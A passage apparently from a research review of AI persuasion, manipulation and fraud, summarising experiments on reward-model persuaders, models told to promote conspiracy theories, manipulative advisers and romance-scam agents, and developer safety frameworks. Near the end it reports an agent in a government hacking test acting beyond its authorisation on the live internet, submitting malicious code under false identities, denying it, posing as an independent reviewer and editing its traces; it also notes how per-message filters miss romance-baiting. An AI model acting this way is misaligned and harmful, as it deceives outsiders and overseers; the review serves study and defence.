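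Imitation made no detectable difference to two openly available Llama models, while the reward model increased their effect by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller one, with eight billion weights, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The reward model added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

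Increasing model size helped less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Someone who wants a persuasive agent therefore doesn't need the largest model, and a small open model also lets them avoid the restrictions companies place on their own services. They do need data on which conversations persuaded people. AISI's policy prevented the release of most transcripts from the 2026 experiments because such data could be used to train a persuasive agent.

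More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Using a language model whose ratings they checked against those of professional fact-checkers, Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. The average hides large differences:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
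| Imitation (Llama models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any of the seven other instructions did. It also lowered the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

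After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. In its summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI suggests that a model making many claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material. This would explain why accuracy falls even when nobody asks the model to mislead.

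In the 2026 experiments, participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). Rewarding a model for changing opinions therefore does not encourage accuracy, because a plausible false claim works about as well as a true one.

### How much planning adds

None of these experiments compared a persuader that plans with an otherwise identical one that doesn't, so the contribution of planning has to be inferred.

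The results with the slowed-down AI suggest that planning contributed little to the models' lead. The same models argued for the same policy and had almost as many turns to carry out a plan. If their lead had come mainly from ordering arguments cleverly, some of it should have survived. Short messages might make a plan harder to carry out, but the debaters' messages were just as short.

In the bicycle sale, the planner's opening question helped because the planner learned something valuable about the seller from the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation by giving some persuaders such information from the start, including the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. A planner that used its first turns to find out the same things would probably gain little, at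 least in arguments about policy. Deep canvassing, a method in which the persuader first draws out the other person's experiences and listens without judging, was less effective than telling the model to be persuasive.

The reward model is the best evidence for planning. It rated replies by the predicted outcome of the conversation, so it could in principle favour a reply that would help only later. It led the Llama models to make about 1.15 more claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim goes with an increase of 0.3 points, which would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. This calculation is rough because the estimate comes from comparing different instructions. The rest of the gain could come from some form of planning, or from picking replies that were more immediately convincing. Unlike the Facebook bots of 2017, the system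 did not simulate the rest of the conversation.

Planning may also matter more for prompting an action than for changing an opinion. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI above the canvassers on every question, with the largest gaps in forming a concrete plan to give and building up a commitment, which can develop over several turns. These ratings may mostly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. But the researchers did not test a slowed-down AI on donations, so the finding about quantity applies only to opinions.

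People's own behaviour can also make an AI more persuasive, even if it does no planning. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of taste, such as the best time of day to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. If this holds more widely, telling people they are talking to an AI may not make them harder to persuade.

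An agent can therefore be a dangerous persuader without planning far ahead. A model that answers each message with many relevant claims, some false, already persuades people better than trained humans do. A safeguard that checked only for signs of a long-term strategy would miss such a model.

### Whether the effect appears outside experiments

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were this persuasive in practice, the results should be visible by now. Campaigns in the November 2026 US midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost heavily. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have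 also done badly. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

The election results are weak evidence about dialogue agents. An advertisement can't respond to a voter, and the experiments found conversation much more persuasive than a fixed message. Many things decide an election, and a four-point polling error could hide a small effect in either direction.

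Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, the immediate effect of AI among participants in the follow-up, the average shift among all targeted voters would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. If they moved by the 1.9 points that remained months later, the average shift would be about 0.03 points.

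In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is even harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI lowers the cost of persuading one voter from $100 to between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people. This is a useful saving for a campaign, but far less than one might expect given that AI makes conversation almost free.

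Researchers pay participants for their attention, and people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually willing to listen. But participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, and their conversations lasted seven turns on average. This suggests that money was not their only reason to stay, and persuaders may find it harder to start a conversation than to keep it going.

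Covert use is hard to count because OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, and a successful one may look like ordinary people changing their minds. Linch cites an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts, some of which pretended to have relevant personal experience, ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The people they argued with were not paid to take part, although people who post there are already open to reconsidering.

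The case shows that hidden AI persuasion can work, but not that it is common. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. He places AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists recent reports of malicious use, including extremist recruitment and false identities for job applications, but notes that these examples do not show how effective the AI was.

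Low response rates matter most to someone who needs to persuade a large population. A fraudster can make money from a handful of replies, and the company behind a popular chatbot already has an audience, since hundreds of millions of people talk to such systems every week, sometimes about politics. The company could influence them by choosing which positions its model will argue for. These people may also return every day, whereas the experiments measured single conversations, whose effects mostly wore off within months. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

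## Experiments in which an AI was told to mislead people

The AI persuaders that beat champion debaters argued for policies on which reasonable people disagree, without being told to deceive. Other researchers have told models to mislead people, to test whether AI can do this as well as it can inform them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it.

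### One model arguing both sides

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI that either promoted or debunked the theory, then asked for a second rating. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI that promoted a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

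Costello and colleagues changed only the instruction, which makes this a more direct test of dual use than the Harvard planner, whose two tasks had different partners and rewards. If people can recognise weak evidence, or if the truth supplies better arguments, the AI should persuade more when it debunks. If people respond mainly to a large number of plausible claims, it should persuade about equally well whether it debunks or misleads.

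Choosing unsure participants also makes the comparison fairer. Firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of the theory, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards trained away. Average belief started at about 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI debunked the theory and rose by 13.6 when the AI promoted it, a difference in size small enough to be chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people, and the results were much the same: belief fell by 12.9 points or rose by 11.9. OpenAI's safeguards made no visible difference, since both versions tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which they were told to.

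Debunking had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion made many people think a theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to mostly abandon theirs.

Participants did not seem to notice which AI was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the promoting and debunking AIs as about equally unbiased and thought the promoting AI had better arguments. But the debunking AI got the higher ratings when the researchers pooled all four experiments and left out conversations where the model had disobeyed.

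People who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Politics, age and religiosity were not reliably related to how much someone's views changed.

### Correcting the false beliefs

For ethical reasons, the researchers told everyone in the promotion groups that the AI had misled them. A second AI conversation then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

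People can therefore recover from a misleading conversation, at least under good conditions. The correction came immediately, covered the exact claims the person had just heard, and included an admission of deception. A person misled by a real propagandist or salesman would probably get none of this. Because everyone received the correction straight away, the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

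### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued for. They added this sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Another language model with web access then rated the accuracy of the claims in all three experiments.

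| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after debunking | Belief after promotion | False claims when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

The instruction removed nearly two-thirds of the effect of promotion and had no detectable effect on debunking. In 14.8% of the conversations where the AI was meant to promote the theory, it did not. It often began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in these conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the rest, the AI did argue for the theory, but less persuasively than without the instruction.

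Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations where the AI failed to promote the theory. Their own figures suggest a more even split. If those conversations are removed from the average, the rise in belief among the others comes to

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

The standard model had raised belief by 11.9 points, so of the reduction of about 7.4 points, roughly 4.1 came from weaker arguments and 3.3 from the AI failing to promote the theory. This split is rough because the model may have disobeyed mostly when the theory was hard to defend.

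The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. An AI can mislead by selecting facts that point one way and leaving out the context that would explain them, which the researchers call paltering. Paltering works well even without the instruction. The most accurate quarter of the standard model's promoting conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly the overall average. A safeguard that checks each claim separately would miss most of this deception, because it comes from what the claims suggest together.

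The instruction is still useful to an honest operator. A company that wants its agent to persuade customers could add it and perhaps lose little persuasiveness where the facts support its case. An operator who wants to mislead people would leave it out. To restrain that operator, the developer has to build the same behaviour into the model, and even then someone with access to the weights could train it away, as the version used in the first experiment shows.

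### Four commercial models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four more advanced models with their normal safeguards. The researchers explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to do so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
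| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. It tried to promote the theory in about one conversation in five, but its participants still ended up believing it less than when they started. The other three models were also among the most advanced of their time, so the difference probably comes from how the companies trained them. Companies often replace their models, and a later version may not behave the same way.

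Claude's rate of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, and Claude was at least as persuasive. This fits the earlier finding that a claim's effect depends more on its plausibility than on its truth.

Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, the proportion willing to post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and either increase could be due to chance.

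People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. In conversations where the model obeyed, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. Costello and colleagues also give a ratio of 28 to 1 for all conversations, but this is a poor measure of how people respond to being misled, because it includes the cases in which GPT-5.2 argued for the other side. The posts were also hypothetical, and a false belief can do harm without appearing online, for example when someone refuses a medical treatment.

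### How often a model manipulates and whether it works

A model can try to manipulate someone and fail, or change their mind with hardly any recognisable manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured attempts at manipulation separately from changes of mind. They tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people.

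Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues. The researchers measure it as the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight cues, such as an appeal to fear or a false sense of urgency. Efficacy is how much the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a group that did not talk to it. The researchers regard a manipulative attempt as a harm in itself, because it tries to bypass a person's reasoning, and treat a bad outcome as a separate harm.

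The project's nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave an initial opinion on a policy, on how to divide money between two investment funds, or on which of two food supplements they preferred. Some then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

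Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion by signing a petition or donating part of a bonus, investing a bonus in their chosen funds, or giving up some of their pay for a trial of the supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, but participants did not know this until the end.

Gemini used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. These figures cover public policy only, where the researchers had checked their automatic judge against human ratings. The effects on participants did not follow the same pattern:

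| Topic | Gemini compared with the cards | Effect of telling it to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more opinions and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Changed more opinions and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more existing opinions, but no other significant difference |
| Health | Reversed more opinions only when told to manipulate | Reversed more opinions, but no significant difference in behaviour |

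On public policy, more than three times as many manipulative replies brought no measurable gain. A developer who trains a model to use fewer manipulative cues cannot assume it has become less able to push people towards a hidden goal. A transcript full of appeals to fear also doesn't prove that anyone gave in.

Among the cues, appeals to fear or guilt were more common in conversations that changed fewer opinions, while disparaging other groups was more common in those that changed more. No cue was significantly linked to what people did. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used appeals to fear or guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

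The gap between the two measures also has a fairly ordinary explanation. Efficacy counts every change of opinion, including those produced by good arguments, so a model with a hidden goal could match an openly manipulative one by persuading people with reasons. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it tracks whether opinions moved the way the model wanted, not whether manipulation caused the change.

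A company can estimate propensity cheaply from transcripts for every new version of a model, but to measure efficacy it has to run experiments with people and repeat them for each important use. Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. The cards were also unusually persuasive there, which made Gemini look weaker by comparison.

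Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, they strengthened their opinions less often but were more willing to act. A test of opinions in the United Kingdom could therefore be a poor guide to what the same model would lead people to do in India.

The studies had no group that talked to an AI without a hidden goal, so part of Gemini's lead over the cards may have come simply from people being able to ask it questions.

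### The effect of a hidden goal

An earlier and much smaller experiment did include that group. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents. A neutral agent tried to help the user. A second secretly aimed to steer the user towards a harmful choice. A third had the same kind of aim and was also given a set of established psychological tactics.

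Participants considered hypothetical decisions that were either financial, such as which product to buy, or emotional, such as how to deal with a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after the conversation.

| Outcome | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
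| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for harmful financial choices, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the one with the hidden aim. With these figures, the gap is still large, but about 27 points rather than 33.

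The tactics had no measurable additional effect on these choices. With only about 39 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points, so the tactics may have had a small effect. They did make the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of those who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only a hidden aim. Even so, 78.9% found the agent with tactics helpful.

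Together with the DeepMind studies, this suggests that the agent's goal matters more than instructions about how to manipulate. A business could therefore end up with a manipulative sales agent without writing a manipulative script, if its customers mistake the agent for an adviser. Participants' own money and relationships were not at stake in this experiment, and people might resist more when they are.

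*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how such a goal changes a model's conduct. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a user asks an AI for advice. In each scenario, 13 models took turns playing the adviser for four turns, with GPT-4o as the user. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, and the researchers also measured how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement.

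They then ran two of the models again with altered instructions. One set gave the adviser a goal that conflicted with the user's interest, such as steering the user towards a particular option or making them more dependent on the AI. The other told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its behaviour as follows:

| Change in score, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Conflicting goal | Instruction to respect autonomy |
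|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabricating information | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Claiming false authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |

When given the conflicting goal, DeepSeek used more emotional pressure and fewer fabrications, and the simulated user's resistance fell. A safeguard that detected only false statements would have shown an improvement. The same instructions hardly changed the simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4, so a conflicting goal does not lead every model to manipulate effectively.

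Emotional pressure was also more common in later turns, so testing only a model's first reply would understate it. The benchmark's conversations lasted only four turns, so it does not measure how the pattern would continue over weeks.

The benchmark measures propensity much better than it measures harm. GPT-4o acted as both target and judge, and people may resist pressure that a simulated user gives in to. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, which a real user would not see. The score changes were also modest, at most 1.41 points on a ten-point scale.

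### How developers use the results

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). These levels are thresholds beyond which a model without extra protection could contribute to severe harm.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps this threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm is reasonably likely to result. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for how large the change must be.

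If a model reaches the threshold, DeepMind must develop safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model. The framework recommends protecting the model's weights against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It advises against costlier security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society has other ways to defend itself.

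King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind bases its testing of models for this capability on the nine studies, and has released the materials so that others can run them. An experiment can show that Gemini shifted small sums between invented funds, but someone still has to judge whether the same ability could cause severe harm in a real market or election. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

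The definition depends on efficacy and leaves out propensity. This makes sense for a threshold about deliberate misuse, since a malicious user can tell the model to manipulate people, but the developer still needs to know how often the model would comply. DeepMind also considers what rival models can do, and treats a release as less risky if similar models with weak safeguards are already public. This provision could matter in practice, because Costello and colleagues found that models from three companies would promote conspiracy theories.

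OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, used to include persuasion. OpenAI removed it in version 2 (2025), on the grounds that persuasion's risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". To be included, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

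OpenAI did not explain which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet. The experiments suggest that persuasion is measurable, at least in the short term. None of them caused harm close to what OpenAI defines as severe. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments also give some support to the view that the damage can be undone, but only if someone discovers the deception and reaches the people who believed it.

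OpenAI now deals with persuasion through rules and enforcement. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates covert influence operations. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits manipulating political views. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators.

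The Model Spec has changed since then. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the latest revision is organised around five values, including honesty and support for human agency, and leaves the document's absolute limits unchanged.

The Preparedness Framework may change as well. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, prompted by a security incident and the hacking abilities of an upcoming model, Astra. The announcement does not mention persuasion. In *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing framework to that model.

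Whether a company has a formal threshold for manipulation is a poor guide to how its models behave in less severe cases. Google has such a threshold, yet Gemini 3 Pro usually promoted conspiracy theories when told to, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was among the four most manipulative models in CogManip. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and GPT-5.4 scored well below those four models, although OpenAI has no formal threshold for manipulation. Google's threshold concerns severe, large-scale harm, so the company has not necessarily broken its own rules. Its framework also has a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less severe harm, but that tier does not cover manipulation.

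## Fraud and social engineering over many messages

Fraud run by people without AI already does far more harm than any of the persuasion experiments did. Much of it relies on social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up money, information or access. In one form, romance-baiting, a fraudster poses as a friend or romantic partner, builds trust through weeks of messages, and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) cites an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

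This kind of fraud suits a goal-directed agent because nearly all the reward comes at the end. Fraudsters earn nothing from the early messages and may even lose money, since they often let victims withdraw some early "profits". An agent that considered only the next reply would have no reason to spend three weeks asking about someone's day, but one with a goal and a memory can do this while recalling what the victim said earlier and keeping an invented life story consistent.

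### The work that automation could replace

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. Most had worked in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates force workers to meet quotas under threat of violence.

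The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 87% of them found targets and built trust, working from scripts and playbooks. Once a victim trusted them enough, they handed the conversation to senior staff, who took the money. If an AI could do all the work before the handoff, the division would need about 260 fewer people. Other divisions may split the work differently.

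A fraud syndicate now has to recruit, house, train, guard and pay its workers, and it needs people who can write in the victim's language. Its buildings also expose it to police raids. Automation would remove these burdens, because an AI agent can hold many conversations at once in different languages and the syndicate can run it from almost anywhere.

Cheaper conversation would also change who is worth targeting. A fraudster gains from pursuing someone if

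pL > c,

where p is the chance that the person pays, L is the amount they would lose, and c is the cost of the conversation. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of losing $10,000, so that pursuing them is worth $100 on average. If weeks of a worker's time cost $150, the fraudster does better to drop them. If an AI reduces the cost to $20, they become worth pursuing. Insiders described dropping people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. With cheaper conversations, some of these people would lose that protection.

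Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, but the insiders they interviewed described two obstacles that had so far prevented it. Trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a commercial model, and syndicates trusted only their most skilled people with the final stage, when a mistake could waste weeks of work. Falling AI prices weaken the first obstacle but not the second. If AI supplied many more trusting victims, the number of people skilled enough to take their money could become the limit.

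### A week of messages from an AI

Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment to test whether an AI could build the necessary trust. Each of the 22 participants, mostly from a university community, texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online, and did not know until the end that one partner was a member of the university's staff and the other was an AI agent.

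The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management. Each morning it received the most recent messages, a summary of every earlier day and an agenda. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it could also restart a conversation that had gone quiet. Both partners followed the same general approach, based on real playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

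Participants trusted the AI more. If they had trusted both partners equally, a difference this large in the overall trust score would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection, and smaller and less certain in perceived reliability.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten people (46%) and the human partners about four (18%). With so few people, the strength of this evidence depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If only three did, it would occur about 7% of the time. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and participants may have found one more useful than the other.

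The human partners are the main weakness of the comparison. They had six hours of training and took part as a regular work duty, while a real scammer has months of practice and strong reasons to succeed. The experiment shows that an AI can build trust over a week, but not that it does so better than professional fraudsters.

Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Much of the AI's advantage may have come from doing more, as in the experiments on political opinions. One participant called it a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive".

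Some participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. The agent recovered after forgetting a participant's name. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Comparing two partners is also much easier than judging one, and a real victim has no reason to make the comparison.

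Asking the agent directly did not help either. The researchers asked three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) five ordinary questions about whether they were AIs, repeating each question 20 times per model. When instructed to stay in character, the models never admitted to being an AI in 300 attempts. Current models may respond differently.

The study also leaves out the hardest parts of a real fraud. Participants had to keep talking, whereas many real targets never answer a first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

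### Drafting messages and running conversations

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders specifically about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the conversation so far. A worker then copied the text into the chat.

Pasting in AI-written drafts makes a scam worker faster and more fluent, but the syndicate still needs the worker to decide whom to pursue, when to write and when to hand the victim over. When an AI runs the conversation, it makes most of these decisions itself, and the number of conversations no longer depends on the number of workers.

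Interviewees reported only early steps towards automating fraud. Fewer than 35% said that some syndicates were testing set-ups in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. None reported an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage, let alone an entire fraud. Researchers have also built agents that conduct simulated scam calls, so voice fraud may also be automatable.

Known state operations show a similar divide. BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence*, a think-tank commentary, describes two probably Chinese operations, "Sneer Review" and "Uncle Spam", that spread AI-generated posts and comments across several social networks. Russian-linked groups used AI to write political commentary that imitated news sources. In these cases AI produced text in bulk for people to read rather than pursuing a goal with a particular person over many turns.

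AI has played a larger part in hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The campaign is evidence that a state will let AI run much of an operation, but because it was an attack on computer systems, it is not evidence that a state has used AI to run deceptive conversations.

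These sources therefore document much AI-drafted fraud and propaganda, but no fraud that an AI conducted from start to finish. Such frauds may still exist, because the insiders could describe only the compounds they knew.

### The agent that deceived a software maintainer

The best-documented case of an AI running its own deceptive exchange with a real person came from a government safety test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an evaluation in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most they could do.

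In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five models never did in their combined 44 runs. One agent left public messages and account details that later agents found and used, so these figures are not clean estimates of how often each model misbehaves.

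In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It submitted the code under an invented identity and wrote to the project's maintainers under other false names. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its challenge.

A member of the public became suspicious and tested the code in an isolated environment. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the test briefly let the agent run commands there, although it obtained no credentials. After the tester warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. The agent then created a second account, used it to pose as an independent reviewer, and vouched for the code. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

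The sequence lasted about a day and a half. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called the episode the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person.

AISI had asked the agent to solve a challenge, and the agent turned to deception without being told to. Many safeguards are designed to detect a malicious user or a harmful request, and this case involved neither. Refusing to help fraudsters or banning them from the service would not have prevented the deception. A company could in principle give an agent a difficult but legitimate task and learn only later that it had lied to someone outside the company.

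The bots of 2017 deceived partners who had at least agreed to bargain. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in anything.

The test's conditions limit what can be concluded from it. The agent's task was to break into a simulated network, and AISI had not told it to avoid social engineering or to leave outsiders alone. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. In several runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. But the error cannot fully explain the agent's behaviour, since AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

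It is also unclear whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

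This weakens the defence that the agent merely misunderstood its situation. If a model can answer the question correctly but attacks anyway, better information about its surroundings may not be enough to stop it. The finding also complicates monitoring, because someone reading the model's reasoning may accept a false belief about a simulation as an honest mistake. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

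Human caution stopped the attack. AISI has responded with tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### Checking the conversation before and after each reply

Filters that check one message at a time are poor at detecting fraud that begins with friendship. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial filters on 250 AI-written romance-baiting conversations, each covering the first week of a fraud. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams, which contain threats or suspicious requests for money, but only 2.0% of the romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, but for the wrong reasons. For example, it classified an affectionate joke as harassment. After the researchers discounted such mistakes,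 none of the filters had detected any romance-baiting.

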